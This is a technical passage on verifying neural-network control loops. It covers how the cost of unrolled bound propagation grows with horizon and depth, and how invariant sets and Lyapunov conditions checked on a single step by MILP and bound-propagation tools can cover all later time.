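with x between −1 and 1. Each step stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back onto itself, which doubles the number of regions. After 20 steps there are more than a million regions, and every setting of the 20 neurons occurs. The running example folds the interval without stretching it, so it has two regions at any horizon. A good controller brings states closer together, and a shrinking reachable set tends to cross fewer boundaries.

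As a rough estimate for a more typical case, suppose each of the 12,000 neurons switches along one flat boundary across the whole initial set. There are then at most 12,001 regions with one state variable, 72 million with two and about 9 × 10¹⁴ with four. A real network can exceed these counts because the boundaries of later neurons bend and can break into several parts, but the counts show why exact methods work best with few state variables. Adding a separate disturbance to each of four state variables at each of 20 steps raises the dimension d from 4 to 84, which removes the advantage of a low dimension.

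One benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, turns random logical formulas into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and up to 100 inputs, one for each true-or-false variable. Deciding whether such a network can produce a certain output is as hard as solving the formula. Verification can also be hard in low dimension if the horizon is long, because reachability is NP-complete even for the networks in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, whose layers have four neurons.

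### Why backward propagation is quadratic in depth

Backward bound propagation has no regions to count, so its running time is easier to predict. To bound the neurons in layer k, the verifier works back through k layers of weights. Bounding every layer in a network with m layers therefore takes

1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2

layer passes. With six layers per step and 20 steps, m is 120 and the total is 7,260. With a cut after every step, each step takes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 layer passes, or 420 in total. (Bounding the states themselves takes further passes, but these are cheap because a state has only a few components.) The joint analysis needs 17 times as many layer passes, and this ratio grows in proportion to the horizon.

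In each layer pass, the verifier multiplies an n-by-n matrix of coefficients by an n-by-n matrix of weights, which takes about n³ multiplications. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) gives CROWN's running time as proportional to m²n³, where m is the number of layers. Doubling the horizon of an unrolled loop makes the work four times as large, and doubling the width of every layer makes it eight times as large. A graphics processor can offset part of the extra time for wider layers by doing many multiplications at once, but it has to process the layers one after another.

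Wu and colleagues report training times that agree well with the quadratic formula. They timed 20 rounds of training on one cell of the initial set, first with all steps unrolled and then with the horizon split into segments.

| Task and method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, unrolled | 9.6 s | 38.1 s | 105.9 s | 185.5 s |
| Vehicle avoidance, unrolled | 14.1 s | 47.6 s | 110.5 s | 187.1 s |
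| 2D quadrotor, unrolled | 8.8 s | 35.8 s | 86.8 s | 152.1 s |
| Lane following, cut | 9.4 s | 9.4 s | 17.4 s | 24.8 s |
| Vehicle avoidance, cut | 14.0 s | 16.1 s | 19.8 s | 25.5 s |
| 2D quadrotor, cut | 8.4 s | 13.7 s | 15.9 s | 19.6 s |

Going from 5 to 20 steps should make the unrolled analysis about 16 times slower, and the measured slowdowns were 19, 13 and 17 times. With cuts, the same increase in steps doubled or tripled the time.

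The formula also partly explains why Shen and Chou found stepwise propagation about 100 times faster than joint CROWN over ten steps. Their dynamics network has three hidden layers, so the joint analysis takes 465 layer passes and the stepwise one takes 60. That accounts for a factor of about eight, and the rest probably comes from the implementation.

Other verifiers slow down faster as the network gets deeper. Chen and colleagues, who solved linear programs, needed 161.3 seconds for eight unrolled steps and 3.1 seconds step by step, a much larger gap than expected from the number of layers. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* compares two methods on a simple linear plant, using controllers with one to ten hidden layers of five neurons each. A method based on CROWN took less than 0.75 seconds for every controller. The other method used semidefinite programming, which generalizes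 linear programming. Its running time appeared to grow exponentially with depth and passed 800 seconds at ten layers.

### Memory

A single backward pass needs little memory, because the verifier can discard each matrix of coefficients after using it. Adjusting the slopes α by gradient descent, or training a controller on the bounds, needs more memory because computing a gradient requires the intermediate results of every layer pass.

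For layers of 100 neurons, the coefficients for the lower and upper bounds take about 80 kilobytes per layer pass in single precision. Storing them for all 7,260 passes takes about 580 megabytes for each box of initial states. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes, the most that teams could choose in the 2026 competition, can therefore hold about 40 boxes at once. With a cut after every step, each box needs 34 megabytes and about 700 fit on the card. Unrolling therefore also reduces the parallelism that makes it practical to split the initial set.

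Wu and colleagues ran into this limit during training. Their loss includes bounds for the current horizon and several earlier ones, and each bound needs its own computation graph. They split the horizon into segments and computed gradients only through the last one, so the memory for each bound no longer depended on the total horizon. They also grouped the earlier horizons to avoid needing a graph for every step.

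Exact methods run out of memory for a different reason. A set method must store every piece of the reachable set, and a MILP solver must store its open branches. In the stretching loop above, a set method would store more than a million intervals after 20 steps, even though together they cover only [−1, 1].

### Unstable neurons at later steps

The counts so far treat every step alike, but in practice later steps are often harder because the computed set of states has grown. A wider set gives each neuron a wider input range, which is more likely to include both negative and positive values.

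Suppose 30 of the 600 neurons are unstable at the first step, and the number of unstable neurons is proportional to the width of the computed set.

| Width of the computed set | Unstable at step 1 | Unstable at step 10 | Unstable at step 20 | Total over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 20% per step | 30 | 4 | 0 | about 150 |
| Stays the same | 30 | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| Grows 20% per step | 30 | 155 | 600 | about 5,000 |

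The last row has more than 30 times as many binary variables as the first, even though all three rows use the same networks and horizon. Real loops won't follow such a simple rule, but Zhang and Xu saw this kind of growth in their two-cart system.

The growth also compounds, because the triangle relaxation of an unstable neuron gets looser as the neuron's range widens, the looser relaxation widens the next set, and the wider set makes more neurons unstable. A larger dynamics network has more neurons that can become unstable at each step, and a longer horizon gives the sets more time to widen. Doubling both the network size and the horizon can therefore make verification take much more than four times as long, even for a method whose time is proportional to the number of unstable neurons. Tighter bounds slow this growth, which is one reason Sosnin and Tsay's exact bounds helped so much.

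Unstable neurons make a network harder to verify even if its function stays the same. Suppose a neuron is always on and its output is v. For any number m,

v = m + ReLU(v − m) − ReLU(m − v).

If m lies inside v's range, this replaces one stable neuron with two unstable ones without changing what the network computes. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a tool that makes competition problems harder by destabilizing neurons while preserving the network's function. In the proposed benchmark, the time limit for the altered problems is three times that of the originals.

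Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, show how badly an exact method can scale with the horizon. They verified a small recurrent network for speaker recognition with two tools. The exact tool unrolled the network into a feedforward one, while the other kept a single copy and bounded the hidden neurons by limits that grow linearly with time. At 180 steps, the exact tool had not finished after 24 hours, while the other took 2.5 seconds. But the faster method is incomplete. It left 931 of 2,850 queries on six larger networks undecided, and it generally proved fewer properties at longer horizons because its limits became looser.

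### Neurons in the plant and neurons in the controller

A MILP solver uses one binary variable for each unstable ReLU, whether it is in the controller or the dynamics network. But an unstable neuron in the dynamics network may loosen the bounds more than one in the controller. The dynamics network comes after the controller, so its neurons' input ranges already include the looseness of the controller's relaxation. Its output also affects the state more directly.

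Suppose relaxing a neuron leaves a gap of 0.1 in its network's output. If the network is a controller that outputs the force in newtons on a one-kilogram cart, the gap changes the cart's velocity by 0.005 meters per second over a 0.05-second step. If it is a dynamics network that outputs the cart's next velocity, the gap changes that velocity by the full 0.1 meters per second. If the dynamics network predicts acceleration instead, the model multiplies the gap by the time step, and the change is again 0.005 meters per second. The effect of relaxing a neuron therefore depends partly on how the engineer writes the plant model.

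Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies only the size of the dynamics network. Several experiments vary the controller and keep the plant fixed. In *OVERT*'s test with a cart on a spring, for example, a wider controller increased the time to compute the reachable boxes from minutes to hours.

None of the closest comparisons varies only the size of the dynamics network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues kept the controller fixed in their cruise control test but changed the type of plant model instead of its size. Dutta and colleagues' slowest loop had fewer neurons than their largest one, but each of its programs covered more steps. Wu and colleagues verified 80 steps with 16 ReLUs in the dynamics network and only 15 steps with 32, but the second system also had four times as many state variables.

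A useful experiment would train dynamics networks of different sizes on the same data and verify each with the same controller, initial set and horizon, including the network's error as a disturbance. A smaller network usually fits the plant less well, so its disturbance is larger, which widens the reachable sets and makes more neurons unstable. Shrinking the network too far could therefore make verification slower. In *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems*, Yang, Mo and Xiang (2024) replaced one 200-neuron model with several 20-neuron models for different regions. The squared error was about four to five times as large, and they measured training time instead of verification time.

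### A test with 72 state variables

Shen and Chou analyzed the system with the largest state dimension in this line of work, a swarm of six quadrotors with 12 state variables each, or 72 in total. The quadrotors fly in six different directions while spring-like forces pull them toward the center of the swarm. The initial positions and velocities are uncertain by 0.05, and the analysis covers 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, or two seconds of flight.

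The analysis took 0.198 seconds for the swarm and 0.140 seconds for one quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Memory grows with the square of the number of state variables, because each affine set contains a matrix that relates every current variable to every initial one. This matrix has 156 entries for one quadrotor and 5,256 for the swarm, but the running time grew by only 41% because a graphics processor handles the entries in parallel.

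The result provides little evidence about dynamics networks, however, because the swarm's dynamics appear to be analytic. Shen and Chou give rigid-body equations for the quadrotor and don't mention a learned model or a neural controller for the swarm. The discrete-time neural plant models in the same paper have three state variables for a quadrotor and five for the robot that pushes an object. The swarm may also be easier than its size suggests, because the quadrotors affect one another only through the spring forces.

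Their robot arm, whose ten joints are tightly linked, supports this reading. It has 40 state variables, and analyzing it without splitting took only 0.053 seconds, less than the single quadrotor took. But its bounds were looser than the swarm's, even though the arm has fewer state variables. The computed range of the arm's tip was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled range in one direction and 1.96 times as wide in the other.

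The oscillator test by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues showed that the state dimension has a much larger effect on running time with other tools. The effect of input uncertainty varied across their six random networks. Quadrupling it raised the time for the second-largest network from 168 to 1,226 seconds, but for the largest only from 224 to 244.

### What the competitions measure

The 2026 benchmarks for the annual verification competition include an image classifier with 138 million parameters (Ladner et al.). If every layer has 100 neurons, the 20-step loop in this section has about 1.2 million weights, less than 1% as many. But the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. A typical property of the classifier concerns small changes to one image, which may leave most neurons stable. A safety property of a loop covers a whole region of states, and any looseness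 in the bounds at one step carries over to the next.

The same competition's control benchmarks are much smaller. One, cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. Each network combines the controller, the dynamics and a safety certificate, and the property must hold over the whole bounded state space. Another benchmark contains the ReLU model of a 2D quadrotor. The conditions in both benchmarks cover a single time step, so the results don't show how tools perform over a long horizon.

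Verification of small controllers has clearly progressed. The benchmarks include the 45 collision-avoidance networks used to test Reluplex. Verifying their properties originally took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

ARCH-COMP, a separate annual competition for closed loops, has a category for neural controllers of continuous and hybrid plants. The cruise control system that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested comes from this category. The original benchmark describes the plant with equations, so they had to train the neural versions themselves.

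## Conditions on one step that cover all later time

Unrolling makes the network deeper with every step, and a proof for 30 steps doesn't cover step 31. A verifier can avoid both problems by proving a condition on a single copy of the composed step network g, provided the condition carries over from each step to the next. The single-step control benchmarks in the verification competition test such conditions.

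### Invariant sets

A set S is invariant if g(x) is in S for every x in S. Suppose S is invariant, contains the initial set X₀, and doesn't overlap the unsafe set B. Then x₀ is in S, so x₁ is in S, and so on, and the loop stays safe however long it runs.

In the running example, the next state is 1 − |x|. If x lies in [−1, 1], the next state lies in [0, 1], so [−1, 1] is invariant. If states of 1.5 or more are unsafe, checking a single step, which contains two ReLUs, proves that a loop starting in [−1, 1] stays safe forever. The backward pass gives bounds tight enough to prove invariance, but plain intervals don't, because their range of [0, 2] isn't inside [−1, 1].

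A set of safe states need not be invariant. In the loop that rotates the state (p, q) by 45 degrees, the box [−1, 1]² isn't invariant, because its corner (1, 1) moves to (0, 1.41). But the octagon

|p| ≤ √2, |q| ≤ √2, |p + q| ≤ 2, |p − q| ≤ 2

contains the box, and a 45-degree turn maps it onto itself. Since p never exceeds 1.41 in the octagon, the loop can never reach a state with p above 3.

### Lyapunov functions

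An invariant set confines the state but doesn't show that it settles anywhere. To prove that a loop converges to an equilibrium x*, a state with g(x*) = x*, engineers use a Lyapunov function. This is a function V that returns one number, much like an energy, and satisfies

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x other than x*.

Verifiers often check the stronger condition V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. V then shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step.

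If V is also a network, the decrease condition is a single computation graph. The state feeds one copy of V directly. It also passes through the controller and the dynamics network into a second copy of V with the same weights, and a final node subtracts the two results:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    x_next = self.step(x)      # controller and dynamics
    change = self.V(x_next) - (1 - self.kappa) * self.V(x)
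    return torch.cat([change, self.V(x), x_next], dim=1)
```

With two hidden layers in the controller and three each in the dynamics network and V, the longest path through the decrease condition has eight hidden layers, compared with 150 for thirty unrolled steps. Backward bound propagation needs about 40 layer passes for this condition and 11,325 for the unrolled loop.

### The problem at the equilibrium

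Take the loop x⁺ = 0.5x and the Lyapunov function V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. The change in V over one step is

0.5|x| − |x| = −0.5|x|.

This is negative everywhere except at the origin, where it is zero. So a verifier that must prove a strict inequality on a box containing the origin will fail, even though the loop is stable.

Linear bounds add a second difficulty. On a piece of the box running from −r to r, the best upper bound the backward pass can give is 0.5r, which is positive however small the piece is. Cutting the box exactly at zero solves this, because every neuron is then stable and the bound is exact. But repeated halving may never cut there, as happens when the box runs from −1 to 2. For this reason, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, changed the splitting rule of α,β-CROWN to favor cuts at the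 equilibrium.

The user can also allow a small tolerance. In an example by Li and colleagues, the verifier must prove V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) < 10⁻⁶ with κ = 0.1. V can then stop shrinking once it reaches 10⁻⁶/κ = 10⁻⁵, so the proof shows only that the state approaches a small region around the equilibrium rather than the equilibrium itself. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) adapts the stability theory to give this kind of guarantee.

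An exact solver can instead use the non-strict condition V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x). In the example with κ = 0.1, the quantity to check is 0.5|x| − 0.9|x| = −0.4|x|. Its maximum is exactly zero, which the condition allows.

### Why a box is not enough

Even if V decreases from every state in a box, the next state may lie outside the box, where the verifier has proved nothing and V may rise again. For example, if the state in the rotating loop also shrinks by 20% at each step, V = p² + q² falls by 36% per step, but the corner (1, 1) of the box [−1, 1]² moves outside the box to (0, 1.13).

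A sublevel set, the set of states where V is below some number ρ, solves this problem if it fits inside the box. When V decreases, the state can't leave the sublevel set. In the example, the largest sublevel set inside the box is the disc of radius 1. This disc is part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the loop converges.

Yang and colleagues use a larger set, the part of the box where V is below ρ, even if the sublevel set itself extends beyond the box. For every x in the box, the verifier must prove that

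- V(x) ≥ ρ, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

If x is in the box and V(x) < ρ, the next state is also in the box and has a smaller V, so the set of such states is invariant. In the example, ρ can be as large as 1.56, which corresponds to a disc of radius 1.25. This disc covers 97% of the box, compared with 79% for the disc of radius 1.

The condition is also weaker, because V no longer has to decrease in parts of the box outside the invariant set. When Yang and colleagues required V to decrease on the whole box for a 2D quadrotor, a gradient search kept finding violations during training, so there was no point in trying to verify the result. With the new condition, they could complete the proof. They find the largest ρ by bisection, rerunning the verifier for each value.

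### Three networks in one MILP

In 2021, Dai and colleagues proved stability for control loops in which the dynamics, the controller and the Lyapunov function were all leaky-ReLU networks. Since every part is piecewise linear, a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can check the Lyapunov conditions exactly.

Their Lyapunov function is

V(x) = φ_V(x) − φ_V(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where φ_V is a trained network, R is a trained matrix and |·|₁ is the sum of absolute values. Subtracting φ_V(x*) makes V zero at the equilibrium, but the difference of the two network terms is usually negative on one side of it. For example, ReLU(x + 1) − 1 equals x near zero, which is negative to the left. Adding 2|x| gives x + 2|x|, which is positive on both sides.

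One MILP computes the largest violation of positivity over the box, and another computes the largest violation of the decrease condition. If both maxima are zero, up to a solver tolerance of about 10⁻⁶, the conditions hold on the box. A third MILP finds the smallest value of V on the box's boundary, which gives the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box.

The Lyapunov network can use more binary variables than the loop. For the 3D quadrotor, the controller and dynamics network together have 44 hidden neurons. The Lyapunov network has 36, but it appears twice in the decrease condition, so it needs up to 72 binary variables.

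The solver also guided the training. Dai and colleagues compared adding the violations it found to the training data with reducing the worst violation directly by gradient descent. To get a gradient, they fixed the binary variables and the active constraints at the solver's answer, which turns the maximum into an explicit formula in the networks' weights. On small boxes, the average times were:

| Robot | State variables | Adding violations to the data | Reducing the worst violation |
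|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

Dai and colleagues suspect that the growing data set covers a two-dimensional state space well but leaves large gaps in a twelve-dimensional one. The averages for the 2D quadrotor leave out two failed runs of the method that uses this data set, and the averages for the 3D quadrotor come from only three runs.

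They also simulated the 2D quadrotor's original equations from 10,000 starting states. The neural controller brought the quadrotor to its goal from 9,996 of them, including all 8,078 from which a standard linear controller succeeded. These results suggest that the neural controller works beyond the learned model, though the proof doesn't cover the original equations.

Dai and colleagues looked for the sublevel sets only after training V, so the sets were small. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) keeps the MILP check and also searches for the region of attraction.

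### The same conditions with bound propagation

*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* objects that real systems rarely have neural dynamics, and uses MILPs to verify plants with known equations. Yang and colleagues took controllers and Lyapunov functions trained by its method and verified them again with α,β-CROWN:

| Plant | State variables | MILP verifier | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
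| Pendulum | 2 | 7.8 s | 11.3 s |
| Path-following vehicle | 2 | 13.3 s | 11.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 448 s | 129 s |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 1,935 s | 217 s |

Starting up α,β-CROWN accounts for most of its time on the pendulum. The advantage grows with the number of state variables, but the planar aircraft result needs a correction. The verification should have skipped only a small box around the origin, where every state variable is below 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the original code skipped every state in which *any* variable was below 0.1, leaving about 47% of the region unverified. They used the same reduced region to keep the timing comparison fair. With the corrected code, training failed on the aircraft.

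Yang and colleagues also trained their own controllers. They used a fast gradient search to find violations during training and ran the verifier only afterward. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum and 1.1 hours for a 2D quadrotor.

Yang and colleagues then added an observer network to the loop to estimate the state from incomplete measurements. The graph must now include both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of inputs. For a quadrotor that holds its height using six lidar rays, this gives eight inputs, and verification took 8.9 hours. They say the number of dimensions remains a challenge. Known equations describe all their plants, but the same graph accepts a dynamics network.

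### Allowing for model error

A one-step condition can also cover errors in the learned model. Suppose the real next state is g(x) + w, where w is the model's error, and the verifier proves

V(g(x) + w) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much the error can add to V. Li and colleagues show that if ψ(w) never exceeds ν, a sublevel set with ρ ≥ ν/κ stays invariant under every sequence of errors, provided the next state also stays in the box.

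In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + w with V = |x|, we can take κ = 0.5 and ψ(w) = |w|. If the error is at most 0.1, then ν/κ = 0.2, so a state that starts within 0.2 of zero stays within that range. The loop halves the accumulated error at each step, so the error doesn't build up. The limit on the model's error has to hold throughout the invariant set.

Dai and colleagues had no such limit for their 3D quadrotor, so their proof doesn't establish that the real loop settles.

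### Computing an invariant set without a Lyapunov function

Li, Wei and colleagues computed a control invariant set for their learned car model, meaning that every state in the set has some allowed control input that keeps the next state in the set. Unlike an invariant set of g, it doesn't depend on a particular controller.

The method starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which no input can bring the system back into the current set in one step. After i rounds, each remaining state has a sequence of inputs that keeps the system safe for at least i steps. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is control invariant.

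The plant x⁺ = 2x + u, with u between −0.5 and 0.5 and safe set [−1, 1], shows why the method works with cells. Removing individual states leaves |x| ≤ 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and the bounds approach the true answer, 0.5, without ever reaching it. With cells of width 0.1 and one input per cell, the bounds on |x| are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the fourth round removes nothing.

Each round before the last removes at least one cell of the smallest size, so the method always stops. But if the interval bounds are loose or the cells are too coarse, it may stop with an empty set, which proves nothing. The size of each MILP grows only linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

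*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021) instead works forward from the initial set with a fixed neural controller and known equations for the plant. It encloses the reachable states at each step in polyhedra until a step adds no new states. The user chooses the directions in which the polyhedra are bounded, and MILPs compute the bound in each direction.

The choice of directions can decide whether an invariant exists. In cruise control, both cars' positions increase forever, so no bounded box of positions is invariant, but a set that limits only the cars' speeds and the distance between the cars can be invariant. The method verified controllers on three benchmarks, while an alternative based on range analysis failed on all three. However, the method may never stop, and its result is inconclusive if a polyhedron overlaps the unsafe set.

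### Invariants for recurrent networks

Jacoby and colleagues used a related idea to avoid unrolling recurrent networks, with limits that may grow over time. Their introductory example has one hidden neuron that adds each new input to its previous value:

h_t = ReLU(h_{t−1} + z_t), with h₀ = 0 and z_t between −3 and 3.

The proposed invariant for checking whether h can reach 16 within five steps is h_{t−1} ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1 because h₀ = 0. If it holds at step t, then h_t ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. Therefore h₅ ≤ 15, and h cannot reach 16 within five steps.

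An ordinary network verifier can check the one-step condition using one copy of the network, with the previous value h_{t−1} and the time t as extra inputs. The tool finds the slope of the limit by binary search, since too small a slope fails the one-step check and too large a slope gives a valid limit that doesn't prove the property. When a layer has several hidden neurons, each limit can depend on the others, so the tool chooses all the slopes together by solving a mixed-integer linear program.

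Checking candidate invariants took 85% of the running time in Jacoby and colleagues' speaker-recognition tests. Their method still proves a property only up to a fixed horizon, although the network no longer grows with the horizon. The method should also work for a loop of two recurrent networks, because the loop also passes hidden values from step to step, but Jacoby and colleagues didn't test a control loop.

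### One-step conditions or a finite horizon

A one-step condition avoids verifying a deep network but requires finding a suitable V or invariant set. The shallower network can still be hard to verify because the condition must hold over the whole invariant set, which may be much larger than the initial set. On a larger set, more neurons are unstable, and the verifier may have to split the set many times.

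A failed check is also harder to interpret. An unsafe trajectory in an unrolled loop shows that the loop is unsafe. But if the verifier finds a state where V rises, the loop may still be safe and stable, and a different V might prove it.

Some safe loops have no suitable V. The loop in the running example has an invariant set but doesn't converge, because every state between 0 and 1 returns to its starting value after two steps. This means V(x₂) equals V(x₀), so V can't have decreased at both steps.

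Wu and colleagues argue that invariance has proved extremely hard to use beyond the simplest dynamics, so they train controllers to be safe over a fixed number of steps. Proving safety over those steps is weaker than proving invariance, but it is easier and may be all the user needs. In their example, a drone takes 50 steps to fly past a series of obstacles, and the goal is to prove that it doesn't hit any of them.

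The quadrotor proofs by Dai and colleagues show that one-step conditions can work with six or twelve state variables. But those quadrotors only had to hover in open space. Obstacles make the safe region irregular, and a simple sublevel set may not fit between them.

A user can also combine the two approaches by unrolling the loop until every trajectory has entered an invariant set and checking that none reaches an unsafe state on the way. For example, if x⁺ = 0.5x starts in [−8, 8], three unrolled steps bring every state into [−1, 1], and a one-step check that [−1, 1] is invariant covers all later steps. The 2018 proofs by Dutta, Jha and colleagues for loops of two networks had this form.
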